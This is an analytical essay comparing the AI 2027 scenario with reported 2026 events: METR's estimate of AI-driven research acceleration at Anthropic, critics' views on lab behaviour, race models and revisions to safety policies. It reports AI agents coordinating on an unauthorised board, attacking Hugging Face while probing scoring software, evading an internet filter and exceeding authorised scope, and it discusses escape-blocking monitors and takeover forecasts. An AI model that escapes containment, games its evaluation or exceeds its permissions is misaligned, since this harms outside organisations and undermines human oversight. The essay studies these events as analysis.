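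The tests also favour work that is easy to mark, so the score may exaggerate how much better the models are at messier jobs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because it contains more coding and computer tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skill matters more for a feedback loop.

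### Is AI causing the speed-up?

The takeoff in AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, so that each gain makes the next one come sooner. A new training method could make progress faster for a while without starting such a loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

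A company can also get a sudden gain in capability by training a bigger model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that came closest to a sudden leap in 2026. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new and larger class of model. If so, progress might slow back towards its earlier pace afterwards. But METR, which had much better information, was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration it measured.

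METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain and that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet make the advances by itself. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

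In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported much higher figures, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such polls are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

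Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, progress might only double in speed. Suppose that half of a project's time goes to staff work and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. If staff work goes 12 times faster and the waiting doesn't change, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54 per cent, of its former time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, approached the same question through the amount of code. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if each line was as good as before, AI coding tools must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption about quality. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a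 clearer test of such claims: whether the company would be just as happy without AI if every employee could do four hours' work in each hour. It called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

So there is reasonable evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, and weaker evidence that AI was the main cause.

### Behind the story and ahead of it

On 10 November the *AI 2027* team dropped much of its earlier caution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's report that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as normal. The arithmetic is roughly that a speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7. They calculated that this estimate put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

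The five-month figure depends on how one converts the story's multipliers into overall speed. If half of progress comes from better algorithms, an overall speed of 1.7 needs an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4, because half of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By this simple conversion, Anthropic was about level with OpenBrain in November 2026.

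Being 25 per cent slower than the story and five months ahead of it sounds like a contradiction, but the figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it compares | Whose progress | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 per cent, Lifland and Kokotajlo | Gains on many measures, including revenue, with the story's predictions | Leading AI companies | 2025 |
| 70 to 90 per cent, Lifland and colleagues | The same, with newer data | Leading AI companies | Up to August 2026 |
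| 1.9 times, METR | Gains in test scores with the company's own earlier gains | Anthropic, including unreleased models | Since October 2025 |
| Five months ahead, Lifland and colleagues | The speed-up that AI causes with the same speed-up in the story | Anthropic | Autumn 2026 |

The grades measure how far the industry had come since the story began, while METR measured how fast one company was progressing at the end of that time. The industry could be behind the story's schedule even if that company was by then progressing faster than the schedule requires. The grades also average in things such as company valuations, which have little to do with whether AI can do research.

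The current speed of progress, if it lasts, is more useful for predicting a takeoff than the distance covered. The forecasters found the new figure very surprising. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. Now all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, whereas Lifland's median had been around 2030.

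They tried several methods, which gave dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027, but the same model had given such a speed-up a very low probability. They published quickly, warned readers of possible errors, and had not settled on why the model had gone wrong.

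The new forecast depends heavily on METR's figure of 80 per cent for AI's share of the extra speed. If AI caused only 30 per cent, its contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Anthropic would still be moving fast, but there would be much less reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

### What others made of it

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months. In a later post on the update, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AIs might take over within six to 12 months and wanted a pause.

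Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's report the day it came out. In his post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how the company measured up to its safety policy.

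None of these people could point the public to the strongest evidence. METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on commercial grounds and said the details could also show competitors how to go faster.

A competitor could learn something from the missing pages, so the excuse has some merit. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had already understated the acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, while METR, which had also read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one indicator in it.

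A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company declined. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that these didn't prevent it from showing the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

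## Did critics believe the way the companies behave?

Most critics of *AI 2027* disputed its dates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, noted this about three months after publication in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) and focused on other issues. Someone can reject the dates and still find OpenBrain's behavior believable, because a company could hide its best model and refuse a pause in 2035 as easily as in 2027. Max Harms of MIRI accepts most of the timetable, placing humans' loss of control in 2028 instead of late 2027, but thinks OpenBrain behaves better than a real company would.

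### Less careful than OpenBrain

In his commentary for MIRI, Harms predicts that real companies will have worse security than OpenBrain, less concern for safety and more rogue agents. He expects companies to put less emphasis on security in 2026, because anyone who wants a model like Agent-1 can wait a few months and get one free from Meta or somebody else. By mid-2027 he expects several spies in every major Western lab. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an account of a 2025 interview, reports that the companies' security experts tell Kokotajlo that China has probably penetrated the companies already and could take whatever it really wanted. But Harms doubts that China would steal Agent-2's weights so early, because he thinks it would rather use its spies to collect research ideas.

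Harms expects that by August 2027 several models as capable as Agent-3 will have tried to escape their data centres, fallen for traps and lied to their operators. He thinks only alignment researchers will care. He also expects clumsier agents to be loose on the internet already, earning money by flattering people and begging. OpenBrain's leaders can say that nothing has visibly gone wrong, but the leaders Harms imagines would have seen these incidents happen. Their if-then commitments would fail because everybody knew about the incidents but nobody treated them as a reason to act.

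Harms also suggests a motive for keeping a suspect model running that barely comes up in OpenBrain's debate. He expects many people, including employees and some leaders of the leading companies, to believe that AIs are persons with rights. A manager who partly believed this might be more reluctant to order a shutdown.

These are one observer's expectations, and Harms offers little evidence about any particular company. They are consistent with *AI 2027*, which says the real leader might put significantly less effort than OpenBrain into catching a scheming model. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly made Galvanic more careful than they expect real companies to be.

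Harms thinks a real company would be more open than OpenBrain, because companies need to release models to attract investors and talented staff, and because people love to talk about their successes. He expects models at Agent-2's level to reach the market around May 2027, whereas OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself.

### Less reckless than OpenBrain

The magazine Inference took the opposite view in its review of *AI 2027*. The reviewer found the scenario less frightening because its bad outcomes depend on leaders acting irresponsibly, and thought it would be far more worrying if everyone behaved defensibly and things still went wrong. He cited the passage in which the Oversight Committee is jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. He argued that great powers fear anything that undermines deterrence, so both sides would understand how destabilising such a lead was and would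 want ways to check each other's capabilities.

That objection works well against the committee's mood in the race ending, but less well against the October vote, when nobody is celebrating and both sides have an argument. The reviewer admits he finds it hard to say what a responsible company or political leader should do, because every recommendation has sensible counterarguments. He writes that responsible and irresponsible action look quite similar from a distance. If so, OpenBrain's executives may be fairly ordinary people making a hard choice badly, which is roughly how Kokotajlo and his co-authors portray them.

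Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the effect *AI 2027* might have on its readers. Inference quotes her complaint that the authors were "trying to make scary outcomes seem unavoidable" while burying the points at which people could act. Her criticism can be right even if the prediction is accurate, because an employee who reads in *AI 2027* that memos are set aside may not bother to write one.

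Kokotajlo described a related criticism from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Ngo thinks the AI Futures Project reinforces a harmful story about a race with China by discussing it so much. He would rather deny the premise, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo replied that his team was trying to start from what policymakers already believed, but he acknowledged that Ngo might be right. An executive who agreed with Ngo would have much less reason to break a promise when a rival got close.

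### Who would stop them?

OpenBrain's leaders face surprisingly little resistance from the people who normally constrain a company, such as investors. The Inference reviewer calculates that AI companies in the story use 80 to 87 per cent of their computing power for research in 2027, which leaves little for paying customers. He expects investors to ask where the profit will come from and companies to sell their models sooner to pay for research, which would give governments and the public a better idea of what models existed.

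His doubts about the money now look less justified. He compared the $120 billion in revenue that the story gives the leading company in mid-2027 with OpenAI's own expectation of $125 billion in 2029, but OpenAI's 2025 revenue was higher than the story's figure for that year. Investors may also oppose a slowdown. *Who Can Say No* (2026) argues that they won't allow one, because they have bet on speed and nobody can take back the money already spent on data centres. Neither side has shown what investors would do if they learned that a model might be scheming.

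Customers do punish some kinds of carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a study of whether insurers could help regulate AI companies, argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on safety for many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that the companies neglect research into catastrophic risks that are unlikely or far off. OpenBrain fits this description closely. It makes Agent-3-mini extremely resistant to jailbreaks, which helps to sell it, and has about ten people in the silo working on whether its models are plotting. An insurer might reward jailbreak resistance, but it has less reason to price a disaster that would leave nobody alive to make a claim.

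Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, doesn't expect existing law to do much to restrain a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. While interviewing Kokotajlo for Lawfare, he asked what would check such a company and said that nothing in place would.

Employees have arguably differed most from their portrayal in the scenarios. In AI 2027, one person leaks a memo, and OpenBrain's staff protest mainly to save their chief executive's job. In July 2026, about 1,000 people at real AI companies signed a letter calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate on it internationally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists signatories from OpenAI including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic's chief executive signed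 the letter, and the company later endorsed it.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found the letter very encouraging, and that before it the companies had basically said they would race. By the time of the interview, he had lowered from 30 to 20 per cent his estimate of the chance that the United States would simply let the race run. But the signatories were asking for a way to slow development that governments would control. None of them promised to stop work if their own company ignored a warning, so the letter is weaker evidence of what they would do in OpenBrain's silo.

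According to Tom Reed's write-up of a June 2026 interview, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks fewer than ten company chiefs and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. That is about the size of OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, although Irving's group would have to come from several companies.

### What if several companies are level?

*AI 2027* has one fictional leader, OpenBrain, with other companies three to nine months behind, partly to avoid singling out a real firm. Harms thinks this picture is "very wrong". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, and he expects them to stay that way because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal research. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. In January 2027, when OpenBrain is well ahead in the story, he would expect rivals to be training agents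 less than two months behind the best.

Companies with equally capable models would find it harder to keep something like Agent-2 secret, since a rival would soon release a model just as good. They would also gain less by keeping a promise to stop. Suppose three such companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). If one company stops, the chance falls only to 19 per cent, and that company gives up its place at the front. A lone leader that stopped would remove nearly all of the immediate danger, at least until the others caught up.

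*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds this conflict into an economic model. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake, but the commercial prize depends on who arrives first. With numbers chosen to represent the present industry, three racing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, while under a common rule it would take 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly.

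In the model, adding competitors may lead each company to devote a smaller share of its resources to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. For example, if a fourth company joined the three above and everyone became more careful, so that each had an 8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28 per cent (1 − 0.92⁴), slightly more than before. A regulator who assessed the companies one at a time would miss this increase.

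*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful about companies that are tied. It models when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Two tied firms both pause if their capabilities are not too far above the level that current safety research can handle, and both race if they are further above it. Safety research presumably takes longer to close a larger gap, so the firms would have to wait longer to profit from pausing. If they also cared about harm to everybody else, they would pause in more cases.

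If that model is roughly right, the timing of a threshold matters a great deal. Two evenly matched companies might both pause out of self-interest after a finding like the one about Agent-2's ability to escape, but by the time they have AI models like Agent-4, neither may be willing to. There would then be a commercial as well as a safety argument for Karnofsky's advice to act before an AI model reaches the tripwire. The theoretical model simplifies real companies, though, by assuming they know how far ahead of safety they are, which is what OpenBrain's leaders dispute.

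### How much of a lead would a company give up?

Kokotajlo asked people who work at these companies, by show of hands, how much restraint the leading company would show. The typical answer was that it would give up one month of a three-month lead.

People raise their hands in front of colleagues and can see everyone else's answers. An audience for Kokotajlo probably includes more than its share of people who already worry about a race. The typical answers don't show whether the insiders differed from the rest of the audience, and few of the insiders are likely to make the decision. They were also guessing how some company would behave, which is different from committing their own. The question also assumes that one company is ahead, and if the companies were tied, there would be no lead to use.

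The size of the lead is uncertain too. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain at the time of the memo. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a later example from the AI Futures Project, with three frontier companies and a lead over the rival long enough to allow about a year of delay. These figures are for different gaps, so they don't form a trend. But a chief executive who could delay for a year would have a much weaker excuse than OpenBrain's for refusing to suspend a model.

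The same paper gives a rough idea of how much safety work the one month from the show of hands would allow. It assumes that half of safety learning doesn't depend on computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. Safety research starts with 5 per cent of the company's computing power. If the company moved everything to safety, a twentyfold increase, learning would be about 2.7 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20). If it stopped capability research and moved only the computing power used for that, learning would be 2.16 times as fast. So a company that paused for a month would get a little over two months' worth of ordinary safety work.

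The AI Futures Project's example also has an 18-month takeoff, and in its last three months the leading models cover the second half of the distance from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts. The month would therefore have to come when the models were changing fastest. The project puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if companies go at full speed, and about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* stresses that its numbers are only implications of the project's judgments.

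Kokotajlo, who thinks the work would take far longer than that, told 80,000 Hours that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, so a company can't rely on fixing each fault as it appears. He also compared safety to a car's seat belts and airbags. These add to the cost of a car, and aligning an AI may likewise take extra resources, including time.

### Does a small lead decide everything?

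OpenBrain justifies its refusal to pause with the belief that whoever falls two months behind loses everything. The Inference reviewer doubts that a small capability gap would grow so large, mostly because he expects much smaller research multipliers. He also isn't sure that AI would give one country a decisive advantage over all the others, since any new weapons would face existing forces and deterrence. He concedes that a perceived advantage could be enough to start an arms race, and executives also act on what they perceive.

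Buterin objects that *AI 2027* lets the leading AI acquire godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario's own timeline has cures for cancer and ageing available by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

Buterin works through the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of four, tests that immediately detect infection by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together they reduce it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that below one and the outbreak would die out. Buterin doesn't claim that humans would win easily, but he suggests that a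 good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI already in a comfortable position from attacking.

His argument holds only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run much of the world's physical security, the AI can't hack all of their defences at once, and it doesn't dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He is more optimistic about computer security than most experts because he thinks defenders with good AI tools could eventually find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He calls the whole argument speculative.

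Buterin concludes that, if he is right, the belief that one must race to beat China becomes more dangerous, because a single dominant AI would leave everyone without countermeasures if it turned out to be misaligned. It is less clear that an executive would agree, because defences that protect people from a Chinese superintelligence would also protect them from OpenBrain's own mistakes, making both racing and pausing less dangerous.

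Suppose an executive thinks that pausing carries a 20 per cent risk of losing everything to China, and racing a 30 per cent risk of losing everything to Agent-4. She also counts the commercial cost of a pause as equivalent to another 7 points of risk. Pausing totals 27 points and racing 30, so she pauses. If better defences halve both risks, pausing totals 17 points (10 plus 7) and racing 15, so she races and breaks the promise.

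So Buterin's argument supports the promise only if the defences work better against a rival than against the company's own model. There is reason to expect this, since a company that pauses still has a very capable AI and the American government can still deter an attack from China. Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it starts inside the defences. That strengthens the case for pausing, but an executive would have to distinguish the two dangers carefully to see it.

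Timing is also a problem, because the committee votes in October 2027 and most of the defences Buterin describes would still have to be built. He acknowledges that his arguments are stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. He expects it after 2027 but still wants to slow it down.

### Disputing the conduct or only the date

| Critic | How companies behave | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harms, for MIRI | Less careful and less secretive than OpenBrain, and closely matched | Much as in the story, with control lost in 2028 |
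| Inference reviewer | Leaders would be less reckless and would have to sell their models | A superhuman coder at any time from 2027 to 2035 |
| Buterin | A lead is less decisive than OpenBrain assumes | Later than 2027, though he doesn't argue the point |
| Huang, of Anthropic | The story hides where people could intervene | Not part of her objection |
| Ngo, as Kokotajlo reports him | Talk of a race encourages racing | Not part of his objection |

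This table leaves out the computational physicist who went through the forecasting code, because he was testing the dates. Someone could accept all his corrections and still expect OpenBrain to behave as described, only later. The Inference reviewer disputes both the dates and the conduct, and he connects them. If AI automates jobs more slowly, companies earn less, can afford less research, and improve their models more slowly. Their leaders would then have more time to think before each decision.

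Harms, Buterin and the Inference reviewer concentrate on leaders, rivals and governments. None of them asks why OpenBrain, which employs people to run its if-then commitments, never announces that a model has crossed a threshold. They also don't discuss what its board is doing, or which manager receives a test result first and how long it takes to be passed on. *Who Can Say No* comes closest by proposing that companies disclose how they are governed. A company could do that without slowing down or revealing what its models can do, and outsiders would at least know whose job it was to object.

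## Have real companies acted as the stories predicted?

OpenBrain never announces that a model has crossed a written threshold. In November 2026 two real companies did, both for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research in its safety policy, and OpenAI released a model it had rated High for self-improvement. Neither company stopped using its models for research, and neither had promised to. Anthropic's policy had included a stronger promise until the company rewrote it in February.

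### Promises that allow for a rival

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI added the clause in anticipation of what a competitor might do, not in response to an incident or threshold. Karnofsky had described a similar escape clause the year before, so the idea was part of if-then commitments almost from the start.

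Anthropic went further. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated Anthropic's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, though it says this situation "has not yet arisen".

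So Anthropic dropped its pledge in anticipation of a rival, before any had forced it to choose. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders make the same argument about DeepCent, but during a crisis. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. That is a fair point about the wording, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that lapses once the company expects another developer to behave badly.

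Some of Anthropic's promises still apply whatever competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists among them protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. At the threshold for automated research, however, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the goals in its own safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In return, it now has to give outsiders regular risk reports.

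Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match their safeguards before going on. OpenBrain would be in neither situation in September 2027, because DeepCent is two months behind and nobody can vouch for DeepCent's safety. The usual danger in these stories is a close rival of uncertain safety, and that is the case in which Anthropic has promised least. The company added in April that it might pause anyway.

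### A model held back before any break-in

Anthropic did hold back a model in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During those months, only selected organisations were offered Mythos Preview. Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is available to vetted organisations through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

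No written threshold seems to fully explain Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. The four in its policy cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic also began holding Mythos back before the break-ins that it and OpenAI disclosed in the summer, so they didn't prompt the decision. The company seems to have used its own judgement, as OpenBrain does when it withholds Agent-2.

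Anthropic differed from OpenBrain in two ways. The public knew that Mythos existed, and outside organisations could use it, whereas only a few hundred people and some Chinese spies know about Agent-2. Anthropic also says that it made a sacrifice, though only Anthropic can say how large its lead was. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

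The resemblance is closer for models Anthropic hasn't announced. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR measured came from unreleased models. Outsiders learned this in November because Anthropic had given METR access.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI discovered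 only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

The attack by OpenAI's agents is closer to Gwern's HQU, which escapes while its researcher is asleep, than to anything in *AI 2027*. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and the victim noticed first. But OpenAI then moved to contain the agents and slowed its training. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

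OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that new tools alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. This pause happens if managers do nothing, whereas OpenBrain's emergency shutdown system has no measurable trigger and needs somebody to decide to use it.

Anthropic admitted in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Fortune reports that the company built a tool to block attempts to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person. It also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. That restriction would have mattered in the story where MoogleBook gives its model HQU live internet access for practice.

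### A threshold that led to action

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on a threshold it had written down beforehand. In early August it said it couldn't rule out Astra reaching the Critical level for hacking. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on 1 September that the model did meet that level and required stronger safeguards. It then released Astra with restrictions on its hacking ability and, as far as outsiders can tell, carried out what it had decided.

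It is harder to know how much the threshold contributed. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company a few weeks earlier, so nobody at OpenAI could treat a dangerous hacking ability as theoretical. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. A better test would be a threshold reached when there had been no recent incident and a rival was about to launch.

In late September OpenAI paused again, and this pause covered its most capable models more broadly. News agencies linked it to different earlier incidents. The Press Trust of India cited a training run on 20 September in which an agent got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports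 OpenAI's later account that it stopped to concentrate on safety despite losing ground to competitors.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision is the least like OpenBrain's, because OpenAI withheld a commercial product over its behaviour in tests, before the model had harmed any customer. But GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale in November.

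Public pressure probably played some part in the autumn decisions. Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. That pressure is difficult to separate from the incidents, because they helped to cause it.

OpenAI had clearer evidence than OpenBrain's leaders ever face, because there was a victim. Agent-4's critics have only a memo full of suspicious signs. The 2026 variant of *AI 2027* fits these events better, because a model in it kills four hospital patients and people then take the Agent-4 memo more seriously. OpenAI's leaders might also have called the evidence circumstantial if they had seen only a memo.

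### When does acceleration count as dramatic?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a harder case, because the evidence concerns a rate of progress and nobody can point to a victim. Under its policy, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

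- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

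Doubling here means doubling the rate of growth. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of gains, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double overall AI progress, according to calculations by Cotra, who now works at METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Computing power would keep growing at its old rate, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If their labour and those experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that gain, or four to nine times. On these assumptions, a company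 whose researchers had become three times as productive could correctly report that it was below the threshold.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. In July it clarified that a steady or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is reasonable, since steady progress isn't runaway progress, but the company narrowed the definition four months before it had to apply it. The change didn't decide the outcome, because METR found that progress had sped up.

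### Had Anthropic crossed it?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Nicholas Zinner writes in a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

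Cotra wrote on 6 November that the threshold looked already crossed. METR's findings for October seemed to her to meet the policy's wording, since progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason. She was giving her own opinion and hadn't seen the unredacted report. METR's estimate from test scores was close to a doubling, at 1.9 times the old rate, but its range ran well above and below two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

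Zinner traced Anthropic's quickly changing position through three versions of the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain.

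The admission of 2 November is the most useful for judging the stories. A real company told investors that it had noticed an acceleration too late, much as OpenBrain's staff keep finding that events have overtaken their checks. Test scores show a faster trend only after the research that produced it is over. The word "expect" in the policy lets Anthropic act before the scores are available, and it did so. However, outsiders can check scores more easily than forecasts, and Anthropic had METR remove its forecasts for future models from the public report.

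Sam McCandlish, who had promised Anthropic's own analysis on 5 November, is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, as Chan and Huamani note, so he is in charge of carrying out the policy. Five days later, investors got the conclusion without the analysis. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although the company said that further reports would follow. Investors may have heard first because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches points out. OpenBrain's executives run no comparable risk when they tell the President that their models are fully obedient.

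### What followed from the determination

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy commits it to ambitious security research, tests of its methods for detecting misalignment, and better internal attempts to jailbreak its models. It also commits Anthropic to an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious conduct by staff or models. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, such as security strong enough to stop even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe.

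Some of the policy's other duties apply only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, making it "highly capable." One of these duties is to have an outside reviewer examine any risk report that has important parts removed. But Anthropic based its determination on future models, and it has said that Mythos 5.2 doesn't qualify. It could therefore argue that the review isn't yet compulsory, because the company has met the threshold but no existing model has. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has made this argument, and it invited METR in before it had to. The gap is still worth closing, because Larkfield's engineers used the same kind of reasoning when they left out five of the mock networks.

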